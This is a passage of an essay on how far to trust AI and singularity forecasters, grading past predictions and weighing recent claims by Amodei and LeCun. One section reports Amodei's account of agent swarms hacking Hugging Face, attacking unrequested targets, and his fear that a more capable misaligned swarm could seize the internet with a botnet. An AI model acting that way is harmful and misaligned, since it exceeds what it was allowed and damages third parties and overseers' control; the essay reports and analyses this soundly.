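of them will get all five right. Those 31 may attract readers and invitations, while few people hear about the other 969. By the time a reader looks at a famous forecaster's record, success has already helped to choose whose record it is.

A perfect record is still some evidence of skill. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 are skilled and make the right call 80% of the time. About 3 of these 10 will get all five right, and so will about 31 of the 990 who are guessing. A person with a perfect record then has about a 10% chance of being skilled, compared with 1% for someone picked at random. After ten correct calls, the chance rises to just over 50%.

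That calculation assumes that the predictions are independent, which is seldom true of predictions about AI. Most of Kokotajlo's 35 graded claims depended on language models continuing to improve quickly. If progress had stalled in 2022, many of them would have failed together. His record is therefore much stronger than one lucky guess but weaker than 35 separate successes. The same applies to sceptics who made a dozen predictions that all relied on progress slowing down.

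One remedy is to grade the predictions people make after they have become known for being right. Luu trusts Yegge's record partly because Yegge continued to be accurate after Luu had noticed him. By this standard, *AI 2027* is a better test of Kokotajlo than the 2021 essay. People noticed the essay largely because it had come true, whereas *AI 2027* was famous before anyone could grade it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) also lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed its scenario. It has done less well than the essay, as one would expect if luck had played some part in the earlier success, though it also made bolder claims.

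### When a correct prediction is a bad sign

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), the management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Good forecasters seldom predict extreme results, because such results are rare and the evidence for them is usually weak. People who overreact to weak evidence predict extreme results often, so, like Tetlock's hedgehogs, they are more likely to have predicted the one that happened.

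An invented example shows how this works. Two forecasters answer the same 100 questions, and 5 of the results turn out to be extreme.

| | Careful forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme results predicted | 2 | 40 |
| Predictions of extreme results that came true | 1 | 3 |
| Extreme results missed | 4 | 2 |
| Total errors | 5 | 39 |

The bold forecaster is three times as likely as the other type to have predicted any one of the five extreme results. If the two types are equally common, 75% of the people who correctly predicted a given extreme result will be bold forecasters, who make almost eight times as many errors. A reader who knows only about the correct prediction should therefore lower their estimate of the person's general accuracy.

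Denrell and Fang derived the result from a mathematical model and found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments. They then tested it on forecasts that economists gave to *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2002 and July 2005. They called a result extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the economists' average forecast. The economists who were better at predicting extreme results were less accurate overall. The economist with the highest number and proportion of correct extreme forecasts had the worst overall record.

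These forecasts covered ordinary economic figures over a few months, and a singularity would be a far larger departure from what people expect. The same logic applies to any subject, but it depends on how often the forecaster raises false alarms. Someone who predicted the AI boom and little else that was dramatic deserves more credit for it than someone who also predicted a financial collapse, a pandemic and a world war for every year since 2010. To tell them apart, the reader needs a complete list of each forecaster's predictions, and can then grade all of them instead of guessing from a single success.

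A forecaster can also avoid the problem by giving a probability. Suppose most people put the chance of some breakthrough at 1% and one person says 15%. If it happens, that person's Brier score for the question is 0.72, better than the others' 0.98, and they can take credit for having seen more than the others did without having claimed to be sure. If it doesn't happen, the penalty is only about 0.02.

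## Whether short-range accuracy carries over to the singularity

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay got much of the next three years right, which makes people more willing to believe him about superintelligence. They assume that someone who is right about next year's AI is also likely to be right about the singularity. That assumption could be wrong because forecasting skill may fade as the date gets further away, or because skill at predicting what AI can do may not extend to predicting how it will affect human affairs. Nobody can test either possibility on the singularity itself, so the evidence has to come from forecasts on other questions.

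### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject-matter experts took part in a tournament on threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether those who did well on short-range questions held particular views about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* grades the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025.

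Both groups underestimated AI. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities they had assigned to what then happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The actual top score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The actual top score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The actual top score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
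| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The two groups' Brier scores on the olympiad are close, at 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. The likelihood ratio is more informative. The experts had thought the gold medal 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters had, so a reader who had trusted both groups equally about AI should afterwards have favoured the experts by 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1, but that is far too high, because all four depended on the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models.

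The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Expecting fast progress made forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen, which is a problem for anyone who, like Kurzweil, applies one law of acceleration to all technology.

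Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

Yet individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

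### Accuracy and views about 2100

The institute also divided the participants into four groups by short-range accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, so the advice to trust the best forecasters does not favour either those who think AI is safe or those who think it is deadly.

This result is only indirect evidence about whether skill carries over, because nobody can yet grade the forecasts for 2100. But if short-range skill brought people closer to the truth about 2100, skilled forecasters' estimates should differ from the others' in a consistent direction, unless the typical estimate is already about right. They don't, which counts a little against skill carrying over.

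It counts only a little because the sample is small. With 169 people, the 95% margin of error around a correlation near zero is about

1.96 / √(169 − 3) ≈ 0.15.

For a group of 40, which might be the experts in a single field, the smallest detectable correlation would be about 0.32. The 38 questions also measure skill imprecisely, which pulls the correlation towards zero. If only 40% of the variation in scores reflects lasting skill and the rest is luck, a true correlation of 0.24 would appear as about 0.24 × √0.4, or 0.15, which is at the edge of what the study could detect. The tournament results therefore make a strong link unlikely but can't exclude a modest one. A modest link would not help much, because with a correlation of 0.24 between accuracy and concern about AI, the more accurate of two forecasters would be the more worried one only 58% of the time.

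Four months of discussion did little to bring the two sides together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. These believers also overestimated other people's long-range estimates of AI risk. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely when there was less danger of an embarrassing result. If so, a forecaster who is careful about next year can still use forecasts for 2100 to promote a view.

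Honest belief in an intelligence explosion could also explain the extreme long-range forecasts. Suppose two people agree that AI's time horizon is now doubling in four months. One expects that pace to continue, while the other expects each doubling to take 10% less time than the last, as in the faster model behind *AI 2027*. After a year, the first expects the horizon to be 8 times as long and the second about 10.5 times, a gap that measurement error could hide. After forty months, the first expects it to be about 1,000 times as long, while the second person's curve has reached infinity. An honest believer would therefore make ordinary forecasts for next year and extreme ones for later. This does not explain why believers overestimated other people's concern, and the less flattering account fits that error better.

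The example also shows why near-term results settle so little. A result can favour one theory over another only if the two gave it different probabilities. Separately, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. They then looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most.

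Raising someone's forecast from 0.12% to 20% takes a likelihood ratio of about 208. Suppose some event next year has a 50% chance under the concerned group's theory and a 40% chance under the sceptics' theory. If the event happens, the ratio is 1.25, and it would take 24 independent events like it to reach 208. About four results with a ratio as large as the olympiad medal's would be enough, but they would have to bear on whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, and a gold medal in mathematics is weak evidence about that.

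The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The 2030 results will show whether people who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight. The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts may eventually offer a better test because the institute questions the same people repeatedly. It introduced the panel only in November 2025, so any comparison with outcomes still covers a very short period.

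### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest ran a survey asking people to predict how AI would develop by the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 respondents, most of whom came through AI Digest's newsletter and social-media posts.

| What they predicted | At the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
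| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

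The forecasts of test scores were good, except those for Cybench. Some forecasters had extra information, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

The forecasts of AI's effects on the world were worse. Revenue was almost twice the median forecast, while the forecast for public concern was about three times too high. The survey's starting figure for revenue was out of date, but this explains only part of the error. Epoch AI puts the correct starting figure at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew by a factor of 4.8. Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 respondents, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had predicted only about $17 billion.

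The forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating from medium to high for its models' potential to help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise it. According to Epoch AI, the main error was underestimating how much the models could help people without expertise.

The most useful finding for the singularity is that forecasters who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected this later. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about next year's test scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland expected AGI around 2031, while Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued that it is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how far they trust benchmarks as a sign of progress towards AGI. Even a forecaster who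 predicts the scores exactly may therefore have shown skill only on a question that the two sides don't dispute.

The survey provided little evidence about real sceptics, because 90% of participants expected such machines by 2040. It mostly compared people who expected them very soon with people who expected them fairly soon.

### Forecasts decades ahead

The evidence that made superforecasters famous covers much shorter periods than most singularity forecasts. According to Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, which identified the superforecasters, looked one to six months ahead. In late 2026, Kurzweil's predicted date of 2045 is nearly forty times as far away as the upper end of that range.

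Luke Muehlhauser, who worked for the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to find out how accurate forecasts for ten or more years ahead had been, but he could learn very little from past studies. Forecasters had rarely stated probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline for comparison. Many predictions were too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which might or might not include a computer that was good only at chess. Even a precise forecast of how many Americans would be aged 14 or over in 2000 was hard to check, because the available sources disagreed and one of them counted from 15. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies had ever gone back to grade them, so the forecasters had little reason to worry about being wrong.

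In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a well-known list of 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each prediction. By the experts' average ratings, about 45% were accurate. The most successful included the widespread use of computers in business and cheap worldwide communication, and the least successful included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

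Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the list. If this means they gave each item a 90% chance, their Brier score was

0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45,

much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% throughout. They also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, so this reading may be unfair. Muehlhauser defends it with a second list in the same book, of innovations that Kahn and Wiener called less likely. The odds they gave for that list go up to five to one, or 83%, so they must have thought the first list more likely than that. But nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the 100 items were, so we can't tell whether getting 45% right was impressive.

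Political forecasting provides the best evidence that people can have some skill at predicting events decades ahead. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to get nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. All the answers were known by 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, found that specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on topics where specialists had no short-range advantage. So knowledge that improves short-range forecasts may also improve longer-range ones.

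Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. They used only quantities that seldom change, whereas a singularity would be a sudden break. Between 5% and 25% of cases changed over 25 years. They warn that the study was small and hurried, and that its probability scale was flawed. Its results also depend on how history happened to turn out. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had obtained a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

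The same study describes a check that readers can apply to any forecaster who gives several dates. If an event has a chance f in each period, its chance over T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

A 1% chance each year adds up to 63% over a century, but people tend to underestimate how fast such risks accumulate. If someone gives AGI a 10% chance within five years, the chance within 25 years at a constant rate is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If they instead say 15% for 25 years, they must think the yearly chance drops sharply after the first five. There could be a good reason, such as an expected collapse in investment, but they should be able to give it. Forecasts that pass this check are consistent with each other, but they may all still be wrong.

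Predicting a technology is also easier than predicting its effects. The forum post *Futurism's Track Record* gives its author's impressions from reading many old predictions, without a systematic count. In the author's view, futurists were much better than educated opinion at judging what would become technically possible, but they often expected it too early and were poor at foreseeing the long-term effects on society. One reader of the post cites airships, which people expected to capture cities and sink navies. The difficulty of foreseeing social effects matters for the singularity, which by definition includes a change in human affairs.

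### Karnofsky and Luu on the futurists' record

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, rejected the common argument that forecasts of powerful AI can be dismissed because nobody has ever been good at predicting the distant future. He cited Arb Research's grading of non-fiction predictions that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein had made at least thirty years ahead. Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky considered this a respectable record for writers who gave no probabilities and apparently made little effort to weigh the evidence. He concluded that modern forecasts of AI deserve more trust, because the forecasters have spent thousands of hours on research and trained themselves in calibration.

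Luu rejects both the reading of the past record and the claim about modern methods. Arb Research had graded each prediction as clearly right, clearly wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss", and Karnofsky left out the last group. Luu would leave out the ambiguous predictions but count near misses as wrong. Suppose a writer has 40 predictions right, 40 wrong, 12 near misses and 8 ambiguous. Karnofsky's method gives 40 out of 80, or 50%, and Luu's gives 40 out of 92, or 43%.

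Luu also thinks that some of the successes were not predictions. One passage graded as clearly right consisted only of questions, such as whether people would lose interest in sport if computers made the results more predictable. Arb Research itself noted that almost none of the predictions included both a year and a measurable result. A success rate on such statements is weak evidence of how often forecasts like "AGI by 2035" come true. However, Luu concedes that even after his corrections, the three writers did clearly better than the professional futurists he graded.

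Luu's objection to the modern methods concerns a report, summarised by Karnofsky, that put the chance of transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) at about 50% by 2055 and 80% by 2100. In the report's model, the probability ranges from 34% if computing gets no cheaper after 2025 to 88% if it becomes free. The estimate therefore depends heavily on future computing prices, and Luu argues that the people who estimated those prices were not experts on computer chips. He would have more confidence in a plain guess of 80%, since it would at least be presented as a guess.

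Luu makes the stronger argument about the evidence. Without a baseline, Karnofsky had to judge how difficult Asimov's predictions were, and another reader could judge differently. The claim that more effort makes long-range forecasts better is plausible but untested, and the tournament gives it mixed support. Its participants worked for months and easily beat the public, but individually they did no better than a trend line. Karnofsky's conclusion could still be true. Both men wrote before the tournament's questions came due, and AI has since improved faster than most of its participants expected.

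### What a good record supports

A forecaster with a good record on AI deserves some trust when predicting the next year or two. Even then, a reader should first check a simple trend line, and should usually prefer the median forecast from several good forecasters to the forecast of the most famous one.

A forecaster's record gives a reader reason to trust only the steps of a singularity prediction that the record covers. Suppose a forecaster with an excellent record gives an 80% chance that AI will soon do most AI research, a 90% chance that an intelligence explosion follows, and a 90% chance that the explosion transforms society within ten years, for a combined chance of about 65%. A reader starts with 50%, 30% and 50% for the same steps, or 7.5% combined. If the record covers only the first step, and the reader accepts the forecaster's figure for that step but keeps their own for the other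 two, their combined estimate rises only to 12%.

Failed predictions can be more informative than successful ones. If a theory of acceleration implies a large gain by a certain date and the gain doesn't come, that counts against the theory. If the gain comes but rival theories predicted it too, it doesn't support any of them over the others. A reader can therefore ask which of a forecaster's correct predictions would have failed if their theory of the singularity were wrong.

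A forecaster's good habits are more likely than their accuracy to carry over from short-range to long-range forecasts. Someone who has stated probabilities, kept the original wording of their forecasts and counted their own misses will probably do the same with a forecast for 2045. Such candour is also a reason to believe their reports of evidence that readers can't see, such as tests of an unreleased model. It doesn't make their date for the singularity correct, but it makes them more likely to tell readers when they change their minds.

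## Trying the criteria on settled and current cases

Anyone who knows how a prediction turned out will easily believe that people at the time should have foreseen the outcome. People even misremember their own failed forecasts as correct. Armstrong and colleagues therefore judge an old prediction only by its original wording and what people knew when it appeared. Four famous predictions, judged the same way, can test the criteria: the Dartmouth proposal, Dreyfus's attack on AI research, the physicist Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy, and Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists.

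### Dartmouth and Dreyfus

In 1955 the Dartmouth organisers expected "a significant advance" on problems such as language within one summer, but they gave no probability and did not say what would count as one. A generous judge could say the prediction came true, because Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought the workshop a program that proved theorems in logic, although they had written it beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues take the proposal to mean that these problems would be fairly easy for computers, and on that reading the prediction was very wrong.

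The argument for it looked good. The organisers knew that a machine can't solve hard problems by trying every possibility, that everyday language differs from formal language, and that a thinking machine would have to cope with unreliable parts. They described simple models for some of these problems and pointed to earlier successes. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the organisers' confidence came from experience, since they had often solved a complex problem by starting with a simple model and improving it. Computers were also doing calculations that had once required highly skilled people. Nobody had much reason to expect that ordinary sentences, which a child can understand, would be harder. Researchers later learned that the tasks people find easy are often the hardest for machines, a pattern now called Moravec's paradox.

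A sceptic in 1955 could have replied that formal logic had dealt with the easiest problems first, and that philosophers had long pointed out how complicated the mind is. But nobody had better credentials than the organisers, some of whom had built working computers or programming languages and knew from experience what the machines could do. They wanted funding, which was a reason for some caution about their claims, and they had a record of solving problems but not of forecasting. A reader applying the criteria would have been misled into calling the proposal plausible but too confident.

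In 1965, Dreyfus expected progress in AI to stall, and he suggested that digital computers might be close to a permanent limit, so that intelligent machines would need another kind of hardware. As evidence for the stall, he pointed to a pattern he saw throughout the field, in which early successes led to lofty claims, then unexpected difficulties, then disappointment. He thought the difficulties would arise because human language is ambiguous, people rely on context to understand it, and they recognise objects by processes they aren't conscious of.

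Dreyfus had no product to sell, though a philosopher gains standing if AI turns out to need philosophy. He had no relevant training and no record of forecasting, and he contradicted almost everyone who was trained. Armstrong and colleagues think people in 1965 had good reason to find his analysis implausible. They also mention signs of quality, since he knew the research well and much of what he wrote was testable. Removing his name from the paper would have helped him a little, but the argument still relied mostly on his judgement.

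So a careful reader would probably have doubted Dreyfus, yet he was right about the stall and largely right about the reasons for it. He was wrong about the limit, since digital computers went on to beat the best human players at chess and at *Jeopardy!*, a quiz full of wordplay. Dreyfus later said he had never called AI impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues judge him by his 1965 text, which strongly suggests a limit. For someone deciding in 1965 how much to spend on AI over the next ten years, the stall mattered more than the limit, so doubting him counts as a mistake.

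The judges in these two cases had interests too. According to MIRI's *New Paper*, Sotala contributed to the study while a researcher at MIRI, an institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI. A finding that experts can't say when AI will arrive suits people who want everyone to prepare early. Readers don't have to trust the judges about the Dartmouth proposal, because it is public and they can check whether it sounds as reasonable as claimed.

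### Rutherford on atomic energy

In September 1933 Rutherford told a scientific meeting that expecting power from atomic transmutation was "the merest moonshine", in the words of *Nature*'s report. He gave no date. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) points out that he was discussing reactions set off by the proton beam of a new accelerator, and that this method was hopeless as a source of energy.

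A rough calculation shows how hopeless the beam was as a source of energy. A proton with half a million electronvolts of energy releases about 17 million when it reacts with a lithium nucleus. For the beam to break even, one proton in 34 had to cause a reaction. Fewer than one in a million did, so the reactions released less than 0.004% of the energy the protons carried.

This is excellent evidence against proton beams. But to dismiss atomic power altogether, Rutherford also had to assume that nobody would find a better method, which is a prediction about insight. The neutron, which his colleague James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, was already a hint of one. It has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it as it repels a proton. But in 1933 nobody knew of a reaction that would keep itself going, with neutrons releasing more neutrons.

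Rutherford had an outstanding background and record. Kragh (2012), in *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus*, places him foremost among the pioneers of the new physics. *Rutherford's Greatness*, a tribute from New Zealand, describes his mistakes as "so rare as to be quite exceptional". It recalls that Lord Kelvin, the most eminent physicist of the previous generation, rejected Rutherford's view of the energy in atoms, and that Lord Rayleigh offered to bet that Kelvin would change his mind within six months. Rutherford's 1933 opinion was not sudden, because *THE POWER OF THE ATOM*, a newspaper report from 1923, already has him doubting that people could tame the atom.

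Rutherford probably had mainly his reputation at stake. New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* quotes a newspaper that announced, "on the authority of Lord Rutherford", that splitting the atom might multiply the electrical power available to mankind by 160. A scientist who finds his name on such a claim has good reason to dismiss it. A reader in 1933 would have had little reason to suspect any other motive, and would have believed him. Nine years later, physicists in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, and in 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs.

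The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford's private view differed from his public one, and some evidence supports this. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, Rutherford understood better than anyone how much energy the atom held, and feared that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace. Maurice Hankey, then secretary to the British cabinet, recalled that Rutherford had privately advised him to keep an eye on the subject because it might one day matter for defence.

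None of this shows that he thought atomic power was likely. Someone who gives an event a 5% chance can sincerely call it improbable in public and still tell the government to watch for it, if it would be important enough. But "merest moonshine" suggests a chance far below 5%. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford overstated his confidence to calm the public, which makes the remark partly an electioneering forecast. A reader in 1933 could not have detected this, because the evidence was in private conversations and Rutherford had nothing to sell.

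### Hinton on radiologists

In November 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was completely obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

A strong trend supported his prediction. In a yearly contest to sort photographs into a thousand categories, the best program's error rate had fallen from about 26% in 2011 to under 4% in 2015, largely thanks to methods that his own group had made famous. But hospital scans are harder to learn from, because some diseases are so rare that few example images exist, and missing a tumour does more harm than mislabelling a photograph. Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. As with the surveys that asked separately about tasks and occupations, a forecast about the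 task of reading scans doesn't settle what will happen to radiologists' jobs.

The advice also needed more support than the forecast did. In the United States, a radiologist trains for about five years after medical school. If software had overtaken radiologists in 2021, a halt in 2016 would have been well timed. If it took until 2026, hospitals would have had no new radiologists for five years while they still needed them. Suppose that such a shortage does four times as much harm as training people who turn out not to be needed. Stopping then makes sense only if the probability p that software takes over in time satisfies

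p > 4(1 − p), or p > 80%.

Hinton worked part-time for Google, which was investing heavily in deep learning, and he was speaking to an audience interested in AI start-ups. His background made him as qualified as anyone to judge the software but gave him no special knowledge of hospitals. He had been right to back neural networks for decades while most researchers thought they had no future, but that record didn't cover medical employment. A reader applying the criteria would have taken his forecast about images seriously and rejected his advice to stop training radiologists.

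That verdict was correct. In 2025, four years after the earlier deadline, hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists. That year, Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

### One correct verdict in four

| Prediction | Probable verdict at the time | What happened | Was the verdict right? |
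|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth, 1955 | plausible, but too confident | the problems were far harder than the organisers thought | no |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | doubtful | progress stalled, but computers had no such limit | no |
| Rutherford, 1933 | believable | a working chain reaction within ten years | no |
| Hinton, 2016 | take the trend seriously, reject the advice | hospitals still needed radiologists | yes |

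One out of four is a poor result, though a different judge could do better. A judge who held Rutherford only to his claim about proton beams would get two right. One who split Dreyfus's paper into its two claims might have believed the first and rejected the second, but it is much easier to see where to split it in hindsight.

Hindsight may also have influenced the verdict on Hinton's forecast. People now commonly distinguish reading scans from doing a radiologist's job, partly because his forecast became the standard example of ignoring the difference. A careful reader in 2016 might not have given the distinction as much weight.

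We can't estimate from these four cases how often the criteria fail, because people remember them for their surprising outcomes. Suppose the criteria are right about 800 of 1,000 predictions, and 1% of those 800 become famous, compared with 10% of the 200 they get wrong, whose outcomes surprise careful readers. There would be 8 famous successes and 20 famous failures. A historian who studied only the famous cases would calculate a failure rate of 71%, when the true rate is 20%. Even a random sample of four would be too small, since one success in four is consistent with any true success rate from about 1% to 81%.

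In all three failures, the verdict depended on whether somebody would soon have a new idea, and the people with the best credentials knew no more about that than anyone else. The same difficulty affects two statements that leading figures in AI made within a week of each other in September 2026.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to improve their AI models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worried that within 6–12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked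 computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

It helps to read the original, because news reports can differ from it. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes the incident as an agent misbehaving in a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* calls it an experiment by the two companies. Amodei instead describes cyberattacks on targets that the agents had not been asked to attack.

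The evidence for his first reason has improved since he wrote. METR's measurements inside Anthropic support it, though they show the faster period starting in October 2025, not in the summer.

The evidence for the botnet is much weaker. One incident shows that agents can behave this way, but not how much more capable they would have to be to keep control of the internet while people tried to take it back. Amodei doesn't explain how he arrived at 6–12 months. He also writes that his "worry" is that a swarm "could be capable" of this, without saying how likely he thinks it is.

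His company was preparing to sell shares to the public when the essay appeared. The shares were trading by the time he published a sequel on 30 November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that they rose about 8% that morning after dipping below their initial price the week before. One morning's trading shows that the warning didn't frighten investors, but not that he wrote it for them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a video start-up, complained that the rules would shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

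In Amodei's favor, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists steps that Anthropic was taking by itself. The company delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on more capable ones during the first 14 days after training. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay that sets a company back against its competitors is better evidence of sincerity than a warning, but outsiders can't tell whether the training would otherwise have started in November.

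Critics who are more worried than Amodei think the steps are far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares them to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that reaching a dangerous level would take six more generations of models. Over that span, Anthropic's own 14-day wait would add up to 84 days, and the 60–90 day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require would add up to 12–18 months. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On these figures, the proposed law is consistent with his warning because it would come close to providing that time, but Anthropic's own wait falls well short.

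Amodei has worked in AI since 2014 and on its risks since 2016, long before he had a company to promote. He sees unreleased models, but he is not a specialist in network security. He tends to predict dates that are too early. In March 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. More than a year later, according to Freedom Bunker, Claude was writing over 80% of the new code at Anthropic, where the figure is probably unusually high. He was wrong about the date, but a reader who had dismissed the forecast would have been further off.

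His more important forecast for the singularity came earlier in 2026, when he wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation without human help. That forecast can be judged at the start of 2028. In November he thought AI still couldn't build its next generation without human help but might be able to in the near future.

### LeCun on language models

Four days after Amodei's first essay, LeCun spoke at Sciences Po, a university in Paris. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that language models are very limited and "not a viable path" (in translation) to human-like intelligence. He accepted that intelligence superior to ours will probably emerge one day, but not within the next three years.

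The three-year claim has a deadline of September 2029, but the claim about the viable path has none. If a system reached human level, the two sides could still argue over whether it was a language model.

He thinks text alone can't teach a machine how the physical world works, so he favours a design called JEPA, which learns an internal picture of its surroundings and predicts how that picture will change. If a ball rolls behind a chair, such a system should predict roughly where it will come out, without predicting every detail of the image.

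LeCun has since offered some evidence. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) reports on a study of 29 October in which he and Randall Balestriero claim that a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If other researchers confirm the result, it will show that size isn't all that matters and that LeCun's approach may be more efficient. To show that language models can't get there, he would need evidence that the gap remains however people train them.

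LeCun has as much at stake as Amodei. *L'ancien directeur de l'IA chez Meta, Yann LeCun, lève 1 milliard $* reports that he raised $1.03 billion for AMI, a four-month-old company with no product, to pursue world models instead of ever larger chatbots. But he held this view before he had the company. He called human-level AI a distant goal in 2024, and he left Meta in November 2025 after disagreeing with its emphasis on language models. His belief probably led to the investment rather than the reverse, though he now has much more to lose by changing his mind.

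He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, who both disagree with him about the danger. He has had one great success against majority opinion. Antena 3's *„Este un dezastru”. Pionierul AI care a primit „Nobelul” informaticii avertizează* recounts how he took up neural networks as a student, when most researchers saw no future in them. His record on language models is weaker. In January 2022 he said that no system trained on text would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots soon answered questions about this correctly.

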